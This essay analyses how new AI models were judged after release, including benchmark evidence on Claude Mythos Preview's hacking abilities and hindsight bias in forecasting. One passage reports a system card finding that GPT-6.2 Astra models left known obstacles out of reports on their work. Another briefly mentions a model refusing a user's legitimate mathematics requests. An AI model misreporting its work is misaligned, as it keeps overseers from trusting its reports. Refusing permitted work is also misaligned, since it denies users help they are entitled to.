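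McKay Wrigley was far more enthusiastic in *My Thoughts on Claude Opus 4.5*, written after about two weeks of use. He thought the model could now do real work reliably for longer periods, and was surprised that more people weren't treating its release as a major moment. He suspected that Thanksgiving and the NeurIPS conference had delayed the discussion by two weeks.

On 4 January Willison (2026) wrote that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seemed to represent "an inflection point". He thought the models had improved only incrementally, but enough to open up many much harder programming problems. He dated both models to November, although OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December. In a later heading for posts on the subject he named GPT-5.1 instead, so even a careful observer wasn't entirely sure which models had made the difference.

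In early 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert agreed in the Interconnects article *Claude Code Hits Different* that something had changed. But he found the timing odd, because the improvement he noticed had come weeks after Anthropic added Opus 4.5 to Claude Code.

By February many people were describing the change. In posts that Willison collected, the writer and former software executive Paul Ford dated the sudden improvement to November. On 26 February Willison quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that coding agents (programs that write and run code on their own) "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Max Woolf, who had been sceptical of coding agents, described giving Opus 4.5 and its successors tasks that would have taken him months. He complained that he couldn't say how much better these models were without sounding like a promoter.

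### Why did opinion change weeks after the release?

METR's measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 was a good release but not an extraordinary one. METR first estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and that of Opus 4.5, released 109 days later, at 4 hours 49 minutes. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that the horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year. At that pace, the gain from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 would have taken about 145 days, so Opus 4.5 was about five weeks ahead, which is well within METR's margin of error.

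An ordinary gain in capability can still change how people work if it takes them past the point where handing over a task saves time. Suppose a programmer has a task that would take her an hour. Explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes ten minutes. If the agent fails, she spends another half hour cleaning up and then does the task herself. With a 40% success rate, handing the task over takes 64 minutes on average, which is longer than doing it herself. At 50% it takes 55 minutes, and at 70% it takes 37.

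This explanation fits Willison's description of January well, and the success rate may have risen quickly, since small gains in accuracy at each step add up over a long task. It explains the dates less well. Many programmers remember reaching this point in the same few weeks, but they have different tasks and lose different amounts of time when an agent fails, so they should have reached it in different months.

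Changes to the harness could have affected everyone at once. Lambert suspected that a small product change had produced large gains, "real (or perceived)". Wrigley thought an agent's harness mattered almost as much as its model, and praised Claude Code's new planning mode and its better handling of long sessions. A better harness could also help explain why Willison didn't slow down when he returned to Sonnet 4.5, because he would have kept most of the harness's benefit. But a change to Claude Code can't account for his good results with GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's Codex. In December he used them to translate a whole software library into another programming language in four and a half hours, and it went better than he had expected. Running Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 in both the November and January versions of Claude Code could have separated the effects of model and harness.

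The software author Martin Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, also points to the Christmas break, which gave people who were usually too busy a couple of weeks to try the new models. That would explain the delay and why so many reports arrived together. Free time alone doesn't explain why the reports were favourable, since people could equally have used it to find faults, but it may have helped a little that they spent the holiday on their own projects. Ford, for example, finished projects that had sat in folders for a decade or more. Lambert noted that agents were much easier to use for building something from scratch than for working on a company's existing software.

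Some writers probably described a sudden break in November because others already had. Fowler quotes Willison's note, and Willison gathered ten posts under a label that included the words "November 2025 inflection". A writer who has seen the change described this way is likely to describe his own experience similarly, so a dozen such accounts are weaker evidence than a dozen independent ones. Imitation alone seems unlikely to have sustained the change, though. Fowler also quotes the programmer Adam Tornhill, who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025, after almost forty years, and had directed agents to write everything since. People are less likely to give up such a long habit for a tool that doesn't work than to repeat a fashionable opinion for a few weeks.

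Karpathy's version is too strong. He allowed for "a number of asterisks", but Willison's weekend is a fairly large exception, because an older model was already doing serious programming for him at full speed in November. Most plausibly, several models and their harnesses improved at roughly the usual pace, this made agents worth using for many more people, and the holiday gave those people a chance to find out at the same time. If so, Opus 4.5 made new uses practical but wasn't much of a capability jump.

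We know less about how much useful software this produced. Ford estimated that he would once have charged $350,000 to convert a friend's dataset, a job he had just done with Claude Code. The figure gives an idea of how much labour the agent replaced, but not of what the result was worth, because nobody had offered to pay that price.

### GPT-5: a verdict set by the name

Early testers gave GPT-5 rave reviews, but most observers were underwhelmed when OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025. A researcher quoted in Krietzberg's *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) expected the model to be better than its predecessors but "a disappointment relative to what people were expecting". One expert who commented for the Science Media Centre considered most of its advances far short of the dramatic leaps of some earlier releases. New Scientist wrote that the model's "modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing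 down", a conclusion that Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* quoted and disputed.

The critics were right that GPT-5 was only a small step beyond the models just before it. It did about as well as OpenAI's own o3 on several coding benchmarks, and xAI's Grok 4 clearly beat it on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and OpenAI's o1, released eight months earlier, scores 142.7. That is a pace of about 11 points a year, a little below the 14 that has been normal for reasoning models. (o1 had been unusually far ahead of its own trend, so any successor would look slow beside it.)

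GPT-5 scores 23.8 points higher than GPT-4, which scores 126.2, but about 70% of that gain had already arrived with o1. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-5's 50% time horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, whereas GPT-4's had been 36 times GPT-3's. The later gain was smaller but took about 29 months, compared with about 33 between the GPT-3 paper and GPT-4. The horizon doubled every six and a half months in the earlier period and slightly faster in the later one.

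In Zvi's *GPT-5*, one user describes trying to compare a June 2023 version of GPT-4 with current models and struggling to find an interesting task that the old model could do. None of the code it wrote worked. Another commenter thought OpenAI should have used the name GPT-5 for o3.

The name mattered because earlier whole numbers had marked huge increases in scale. Rohan Pandey, who had worked on GPT-5 at OpenAI, said that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each used about 100 times as much computing power for their initial training as the one before, and that GPT-5 had not. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* includes his comment. Its author had at first called the model a "surprisingly incremental release", but decided a day later that he and others had been too hasty. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, put GPT-5 somewhat above the trend.

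AI Safety Newsletter's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5* said it was unrealistic to expect another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, because OpenAI was now releasing improvements continually in response to competitors. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that after GPT-4 lost first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and a typical leader lasted about seven weeks. Someone who tried every new leader would have seen only small improvements, even as the total improvement kept growing.

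Greenblatt had a better reason than the name to be disappointed in GPT-5. He had seen reasonably strong arguments that AI might improve very fast in 2025, perhaps reaching a time horizon of eight hours by August, but it reached only a little over two. He concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. GPT-5 was therefore good evidence against a sudden acceleration, but poor evidence of the slowdown that Marcus and others inferred from it.

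Some of the public's complaints were about the ChatGPT product, in which GPT-5 was a system that passed each request to one of several models. Mollick, quoted by Willison (2025), explained that unless users paid and knew which option to choose, they sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, possibly within the same conversation. Two people asking the same question could therefore have reached opposite verdicts on GPT-5. On Artificial Analysis, a site that ranks models, GPT-5 ranked first at high effort and below the older GPT-4.1 at minimal effort.

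OpenAI soon brought back GPT-4o, which GPT-5 was supposed to replace. The news site CTech took this as an indirect admission that GPT-5 wasn't a major advance. But customers can miss an older model's manner or dislike change even when the new model is at least as capable.

### Second thoughts about Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff started using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. They were experts with a great deal of access, yet when the company investigated the major research contributions they credited to the model in the first weeks, all of them turned out to be smaller than they first thought, or different.

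In some cases the model had only carried out a person's plan, and in others it became less clear who deserved credit once Anthropic reconstructed the full sequence of events. Someone who sees only the finished result may not know that a colleague suggested the central idea two weeks earlier. Ordinary users have a milder form of this problem when they forget how much their prompts and corrections contributed.

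Anthropic acknowledges that its follow-up was biased because it investigated only positive claims. If first impressions contain random errors, the most impressive claims will tend to look weaker on inspection, even if impressions are accurate on average. Some staff may also have dismissed work by the model that later proved valuable, and Anthropic would have missed those cases by checking only success stories. The company also had an interest in the outcome, since it was arguing that the model had not dramatically sped up its research. The follow-up is good evidence against the particular claims it examined, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic's staff overrated the model in general.

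The company's survey of 18 staff had a similar problem. One person thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four others gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on its harness. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it didn't hold those discussions this time.

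### GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026

By the autumn of 2026, leading models had saturated so many benchmarks that some reviewers considered ordinary use the only serious test left. In *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post on OpenAI's September flagship, Alberto argued that the model's one big problem was being "too good", because its real-world results could hardly live up to its scores. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November and soon had excellent scores, but many users were unhappy with it.

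OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promised more direct writing, cleaner code and better-looking websites. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional work, the company reported a gain of 5.2 points over GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost.

The review by Every, a media and software company with a team of 30, contradicted much of this. Its staff had tried the model on their real work before release. They called it a step back for writing, found its designs strong but unvaried, and complained that it stopped too soon when asked to build something complete. Nobody who tried it went back to it. Zvi collected this and many other reactions and concluded that most were negative. He summed up the model as having "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". OpenAI's Sam Altman conceded at the launch that the company had more to do to make its models nice to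 work with.

Outside organisations had also published scores by then.

| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Level with Claude Fable | – |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 62 | Claude Fable 5.2: 62 at its second-highest effort setting, more at its highest |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 70.3%, for $24,200 | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7%, for about $26,000 |
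| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | 100%, for $4,100 | GPT-6 Astra: 99.9%, for about $19,000 |

These scores support OpenAI's claim that the model is among the best and much cheaper to run for some work, but they don't suggest a capability jump. Astra had only caught up with its main competitor on the two broad indexes, and its gain over GPT-6 Astra on the Standard harness was under eight points. With the Provider Adapter, only cost could still improve.

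The users who liked the model were often doing mathematics or other hard problems with a clear answer. One said it had finished a project he had spent two months on with Claude Opus 5.5, and another said it could prove difficult results that Opus could not. Several used it only for narrow jobs, with another model giving it instructions. Every's staff, by contrast, wanted writing, design and finished products, where the model has to work out what the user would like. Both groups may well have been right about their own work, and METR found a similar division that month between checkable tasks and tasks that need judgement. But the people who answered Zvi were self-selected, and few reported a controlled comparison.

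OpenAI's own tests support part of the criticism. According to the system card, as quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A benchmark that checks only the final product may miss this. A user who relies on the model for a week is much more likely to notice it than one who tries it for ten minutes and believes its summary.

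Early opinions of the model may also be out of date. One user who works on mathematics found it practically unusable at first because it refused his requests, but good after an update. Every's team based its view on a pre-release version, so it would need to retest to find out whether its complaints still apply.

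## A disputed case: the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, mainly because of its hacking abilities. Some people concluded that the model could break into almost any computer, and others called the announcement a marketing stunt. Evidence from the next few months supports one half of Anthropic's claim much better than the other.

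### Two abilities in one claim

In its announcement, Anthropic said AI models were getting better at spotting weaknesses in software and working out how to exploit them, and that Mythos Preview showed "a leap in these cyber skills". Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, splits this into two claims, one about finding flaws and one about building exploits, which are working attacks that use a known flaw. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security tester, compares finding a flaw to noticing a weakness in a padlock's design, and building an exploit to making a pick that opens it.

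A model's ability to write exploits is easier to test than its ability to find flaws. A tester can take a known flaw, ask the model for an attack and see whether it works. But nobody knows how many flaws a large program contains, so a tester who counts the flaws a model finds still can't tell how many it missed.

In Anthropic's most striking early result, Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, while the company's previous flagship managed two, as Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* reports. But Anthropic ran the test and chose what to publish. The same article calls the company's evidence "a highlight reel of spectacular successes" and points out that Anthropic had not said how often the model wrongly flagged sound code.

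### Building exploits

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index called the Cyber-ECI, using a version of the method behind its general index. Some of the benchmarks are puzzles in which the model breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. Others are simulated company networks or sets of real, already repaired flaws for which the model must write an exploit, and only one benchmark focuses on defence.

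The best models' scores on this index had followed a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later in April, was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Estimates of Mythos Preview's lead in general ability varied with the index and baseline, and only the highest reached 7 months.

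Epoch AI says much of the improvement came from large gains on four benchmarks or groups of benchmarks: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, SCONE-bench, and AISI's simulated networks. Anthropic's researchers describe the first three in more detail. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview exploited 157 of ExploitGym's 898 flaws within a two-hour limit, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6. ExploitGym's creators estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws allow the kind of attack the benchmark asks for. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as a perfect score, which raises Mythos Preview's result from 17% to 27%.

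ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and gives credit for 16 stages of an attack. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview completed the whole attack for 21 flaws. The only other model on the leaderboard to complete a whole attack did so for two flaws, using a proprietary harness.

Counting only complete attacks can exaggerate a difference in skill, as all-or-nothing marking often does. With credit for each stage, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model at the time, scored 38.1. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports these scores, citing the US government's AI testing centre and OpenAI. An attacker needs the whole exploit, though, so the count of complete attacks is probably more important for security.

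Anthropic ran the trials of its own models on both benchmarks, which is a reason for some caution. However, university researchers led the work on both, and the ExploitBench researchers checked Anthropic's results and transcripts.

The SCONE-bench score is less reliable. This benchmark tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Epoch AI describes it as a set of 405 contracts and gives Mythos Preview 100%. But that score comes from a remark by Cheng and colleagues that the model exploited every flaw tested in an updated version of the benchmark, which had only 12. If the older models' scores come from the full set, they are not comparable with Mythos Preview's, and the index may overstate its lead. The other three benchmarks still support a lead.

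### Why GPT-5.5 first looked just as good

In early May, many people thought GPT-5.5 had caught up with Mythos Preview. *How good is Mythos?*, a post on the blog Point Estimate, made the most careful case for this. It fitted a trend to the best earlier scores on each of several cyber benchmarks and calculated how many months ahead of that trend each model was. The pooled estimate was 0.75 months for Mythos Preview and 1.36 months for GPT-5.5. Even at the optimistic end of the range, Mythos Preview was only 2.6 months ahead of the trend.

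Epoch AI's estimate a month later was about nine times as high. One reason is that testers had used two different checkpoints of Mythos Preview. AISI first tested an early checkpoint, and so did Microsoft, whose benchmark was also in the blog post. The checkpoint that Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April was much stronger. The early one was close to GPT-5.5, so the people who said so were right about the version they had scores for.

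The other reason is saturation. The blog post calls CyberGym, which tests whether a model can use a description of an old flaw in a program to trigger it and crash the program, the strongest evidence against a large jump. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, and the author thought the benchmark still had plenty of room for higher scores.

Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated. About 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and the instructions don't say clearly that a crash caused by a different flaw won't count. According to Anthropic, leading models can crash over 95% of the programs when any flaw counts. Models therefore probably lose many of their points because of the unclear instructions, not because they lack ability. Causing a crash is also only the start of an exploit, so two models could get the same CyberGym score and differ greatly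 at the later stages.

AISI's set of separate hacking tasks had a similar problem. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a low token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, so the results did not show how much harder a task either model could have managed.

### AISI's simulated networks

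AISI also has two cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. The Last Ones is a company network that takes 32 steps to capture. Cooling Tower includes industrial equipment and is harder. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the results for the early checkpoint, and the May article adds those for the newer one. The table shows how many of ten attempts each model completed.

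| Model | The Last Ones | Average steps, out of 32 | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 3 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | About the same as the early checkpoint | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 | – | 3 |

A comparison of the second and third rows would have made the models look equal. The newer checkpoint did better on both ranges and completed Cooling Tower, which no other model had done. AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can change an assessment of capabilities as much as a new release can.

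Ten attempts is a small sample. If GPT-5.5 and the newer checkpoint were equally good at The Last Ones and completed nine attempts between them, the newer checkpoint would get at least six of the nine by chance about 18% of the time. Likewise, if they were equally good at Cooling Tower, a three-to-zero result would occur by chance about 10% of the time. The two results together are fairly good evidence, especially alongside ExploitBench, but AISI's ranges alone could not have shown that Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5.

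The average number of steps also makes the early result look less like a new ability. The early checkpoint was the first model to complete a range, but Opus 4.6 had already reached step 28 in its best attempt. The checkpoint averaged six more steps than Opus 4.6, which was enough for it to complete the range three times.

The ranges have no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. So even a large jump in ability would not show that the model could break into almost any computer.

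GPT-5.5 was also much cheaper per token, and AISI gave both models the same number of tokens. For the same money, GPT-5.5 could have made several times as many attempts. The lower price matters to an attacker or defender with a fixed budget, but it doesn't make the models equally capable.

It is fair to call Mythos Preview a capability jump in building exploits. Epoch AI says its index shows this unambiguously. That is reasonable for the existence of a jump but not for its size, since the interval runs from 3 to 13 months. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. It found both new models well above that trend but couldn't tell whether they were a one-off break or the start of a faster trend.

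### Finding flaws: the rise in reported vulnerabilities

There was no comparable benchmark for finding flaws in source code with room left at the top. Epoch AI thinks the nearest thing is a private Anthropic test in which models look for flaws in open-source programs and try to exploit them. Mythos Preview caused at least a crash 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8. The odds of success were about twice as high, which is a clear improvement but much smaller than the gap in complete exploits. (Opus 4.8 came out after Mythos Preview, so the gain over Opus 4.6 was probably larger.)

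Epoch AI therefore used the public register of software vulnerabilities to count those rated high or critical at 21 notable organisations, including companies that had used Mythos Preview on their own software. The total was 2.42 times the 2025 monthly baseline in April and 3.62 times the baseline in May.

Individual companies reported similar results. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that Firefox's developers fixed 423 security flaws in April and attributed 271 of them to Mythos. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said leading models had done a year's worth of its usual security testing in under three weeks, but this claim covered several models, including OpenAI's. Anthropic had also given its partners free use of Mythos Preview, so the partners were not entirely neutral.

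Mosk, an economist, compared the 13 named US organisations that had early access to the model with Chinese and Russian technology companies, which Anthropic bars from using its models. The organisations with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the others, and disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws. The rise began in March, when the first partners were already using the model, so Project Glasswing probably contributed to it.

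But a rise in discoveries could come from a better model or from more searching, and Glasswing provided both. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits. Its own search of the OpenBSD operating system took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000, and turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The full $100 million would pay for about 5,000 such searches. If companies had never searched on that scale with an older model, the number of known flaws might have risen sharply even if Mythos Preview were only slightly better at finding them.

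Mosk's comparison doesn't separate these explanations, and he doesn't claim it does. He measures the effect of access to Mythos Preview relative to the AI tools the excluded companies had. The companies with access could also use other new American models and had a strong reason to assign more staff to the work.

Another of his findings suggests that older tools could have found some of the same flaws. Independent researchers, who had only public models, search companies' software for flaws in return for rewards. After the launch, those who had specialised in the partners' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and more in other companies' products. Some may have moved because they expected the competition to be too strong, but others may have found that the flaws they would have reported were already gone.

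### Can small models find the same flaws?

Within two days of the announcement, Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws, published a direct challenge, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. In it, he describes showing small, cheap models the code behind some of Anthropic's showcased discoveries. All eight models recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including the smallest, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens. The old OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small model explained it fully and another came close, but a third reported the code as sound.

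The usual objection is that Fort had done the most difficult part of the search himself. He gave the models the one function that contained the FreeBSD flaw and told them where its input came from. In the OpenBSD prompt, he also drew attention to the kind of error involved. Mythos Preview had started with a whole program and a request to find a vulnerability. Fort says he didn't test whether the models could search a whole program, but argues that a well-designed system can pick out the right pieces of code for a cheap model to examine.

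Such a system would also have to keep false alarms low. At a reader's suggestion, Fort gave six of the models the FreeBSD function before and after its repair, testing each model three times on each version. They reported a flaw in all 18 tests of the faulty version, but a program that called everything faulty would have done the same. They also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 tests of the repaired version, and only one model was right in all six of its tests.

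If a cheap model wrongly flagged two-thirds of the functions in a 10,000-function program, someone would have to check more than 6,000 false alarms. This figure is pessimistic, because most sound functions are easier to recognise as sound than one that was recently fixed. But it shows why a model's success on a function already known to be faulty is such weak evidence of how well it would search a whole program.

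Other companies reran the search with less help. For *Needles and haystacks*, the security company Semgrep gave five older models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files containing the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws. Each model had eight tries. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, none identified either flaw correctly, and most still failed when the testers pointed to the right function.

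Better harnesses improved results, and with good ones, cheaper models could find at least some of the flaws that Mythos Preview had discovered. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes a test of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with a process that splits the code into pieces. The company claims that public models can reproduce, or at least make substantial progress on, examples from five of the programs in which Mythos had found flaws. *Code-Augur* (2026) reports that the openly available DeepSeek V4 Pro, using a harness built for this work, took 2.25 hours and $1.39 to find a flaw first reported by Mythos. This was a single case, and the researchers chose it knowing there was a flaw to find.

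### What the curl scan showed

The strongest evidence that Mythos Preview added little came from curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Someone with access to Mythos Preview ran it on 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent the report to curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, on 6 May. Stenberg described the scan on the blog that also published *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms about behaviour already described in curl's documentation, and one was an ordinary bug.

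Stenberg concluded that the hype had been mainly marketing. Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. He acknowledged that the earlier tools had easier flaws to find, and that Mythos Preview might do better on other programs.

The order of the scans makes a large difference. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and two equally good models would each find a random 60 of them. The first model finds 60, and the developers fix them. The second then finds 60% of the remaining 40, which is 24, and looks much worse. Tests of whether old models can find Mythos Preview's discoveries are biased against the old models. If the second model searched the original program separately, it would find only about 36 of the first model's 60 flaws and again look worse. So the curl scan probably made Mythos Preview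 look weaker than it was, and the reruns by Semgrep and others probably did the same to the older models.

But curl still had other flaws. Within weeks of the scan, Stenberg's team had confirmed twelve vulnerabilities for the next release, a record for the project, while receiving a flood of reports from researchers using AI. If that total includes the one from Mythos Preview, the other eleven came from elsewhere. The scan therefore seems to have missed several flaws that other people found. This is reasonable evidence against the idea that Mythos Preview finds every flaw, though a single scan with an unknown budget can't show what a longer search would have found.

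### False alarms and people's time

Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious. Its skill at writing exploits helps it avoid false alarms, because a working attack proves that a flaw is real.

This could matter a great deal in practice. Suppose each reported flaw takes three hours to check. If 30% of an old model's reports are correct, its users spend ten hours checking reports for every real flaw they confirm. If 90% of a new model's reports are correct, they spend a little over three. A company with the same security staff could then confirm three times as many flaws in the same time, even if both models had detected the same ones.

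Anthropic later published figures that partly address the complaint that it had kept quiet about false alarms. Mythos Preview found 23,019 possible flaws in 281 open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of them and judged 90.8% to be real. By 22 May, the projects had made only 97 fixes, so a shortage of people's time was clearly delaying the work. The curl team accepted only one of five reported vulnerabilities, but Stenberg found barely any false alarms among the twenty or so ordinary bugs in the same report. There is no equivalent figure for an older model on the same projects.

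### The comparison that would settle it

To measure how much better Mythos Preview is than older models at finding flaws, researchers would have to run each model separately on the same code, with equally good harnesses. The code should contain unpublished flaws, so that none of them appear in any model's training data. Reviewers who don't know which model wrote each report should then check the findings. Researchers should count the real flaws by severity and record how long the checking took. They should run the test once with equal numbers of tokens, to compare the models' ability, and once with equal amounts of money, to compare their value to a user.

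Nobody seems to have published such a test of Mythos Preview by November 2026, though a few published tests come close. XBOW, a security company with access to the model, found it substantially better than GPT-5.5 at spotting flaws in websites when both models could only read the code. But XBOW thought GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most purposes because it costs much less.

Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranked Mythos 15th out of 17 at finding one kind of flaw, and an older Claude model found 69% more of these flaws than Mythos did. The comparison was uneven, however, because Mythos ran inside a product that searches for many kinds of flaw at once, and Semgrep marked its answers differently from the other models'. Semgrep also sells a competing tool.

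Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran the best-designed test, reported in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*. They tried 24 combinations of model and software on one real program whose security flaws were not public, using the same process to find and check flaws each time. Together, the runs found 265 confirmed flaws. No combination found more than 60.4% of them, even over two runs, and 14.3% were found by only one model. The most advanced models raised few false alarms, but some other models found about as many real flaws at a tenth of the cost.

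A better harness also helped weak models far more than strong ones. Adding fuller instructions and a map of how the parts of the program connect raised a small model's severity-weighted score for real flaws by 86%, but raised GPT-5.5's by only 2%.

These results fit Epoch AI's view that the best models' main advantage is accuracy. However, the leading model in the harness experiment was GPT-5.5, so Galea Curmi and Wilde don't show whether Mythos Preview would have found many more flaws. Their harness is open source, and someone with access to a Mythos model could repeat the test on a new program. An ordinary customer couldn't repeat it with Fable 5 because its safeguards block security research.

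## Was it a surprise? Checking against forecasts made beforehand

Claims that people saw a release coming, or that nobody could have, are weak evidence without a forecast made beforehand, which is why dxu asked GPT-3's critic what he would have predicted. Memory is a poor substitute for a forecast because learning a result changes what people think they expected.

### Hindsight bias

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 psychology paper, describes three experiments on this effect. In the first, students in Israel read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then gave the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four groups also read a sentence stating that one of the outcomes had happened, which was false for three of them.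 The table gives the average probabilities for the Gurkha war, in per cent.

| Outcome | Students who read only the passage | Students who read that this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8 | 57.2 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3 | 38.4 |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3 | 48.0 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3 | 27.0 |

Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using four different events, which gave 24 such comparisons. In all 24, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened. The average rise was 10.8 points.

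Some of that rise could be reasonable, since people can learn from an outcome that it was more likely than they would have thought. But in the second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. They still rated it 9.2 points higher, on average, than students who didn't know it. In the third, students guessed how others who didn't know the outcome had answered, and made much the same mistake. People can therefore wrongly believe both that they expected a result and that experts should have expected it.

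People also misremember forecasts they really made. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students for the probability of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. They later asked the students, without warning, to recall their answers. Most tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. This was true of 67% of those asked after two weeks and 84% of those asked after three to six months. The effect was much weaker for events they thought had not happened.

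Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page that tracks replications, lists one success and two failures. The successful replication had 890 participants and found a medium-sized effect (0.60 standard deviations). One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda et al., 2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, and only a small effect (0.12) when all comparisons were pooled. The other failure may be the same study, since both looked at depressive symptoms and reported the main result in almost the same words. Hindsight bias probably exists, but its size is uncertain.

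In Fischhoff's first experiment, learning that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it. At that rate, someone who would have given a result a 10% chance will later think they would have given it about 18%. That shift can easily turn "I doubted it" into "I thought it was quite possible", though it isn't enough to make a shocking result seem certain in hindsight.

### Putting a number on surprise

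To check whether a result is surprising, researchers can write down a probability distribution beforehand for a specific measure on a specific date, then see where the result falls in it. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) is a good example of such a question. It specifies the benchmark (Humanity's Last Exam), the dashboard that will supply the score and the hour when the organisers will read it. Forecasters divide their probability among score ranges, most of them five points wide.

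A result's percentile in a forecast is the probability the forecaster gave to a lower result. Suppose the best score on a benchmark is now 50% and has been rising by ten points a year. Three people forecast the best score a year from now.

| Forecaster | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Percentile of a 60% result | Percentile of a 75% result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a slowdown | 50% | 53% | 58% | 99th | Over 99th |
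| Extends the trend | 52% | 60% | 68% | 50th | Over 99th |
| Expects a jump | 60% | 74% | 88% | 5th | 55th |

A score of 60% would be exactly on trend, but it would astonish the first forecaster and be lower than the third expected. A score of 75% would be a capability jump, a year and a half ahead of the trend by AI Impacts' measure, but it would not surprise the third forecaster.

One result tells us little about a forecaster. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect a tenth of results to fall outside the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. With 20 independent forecasts, about two results should fall outside, and six or more would do so by chance only about 1% of the time.

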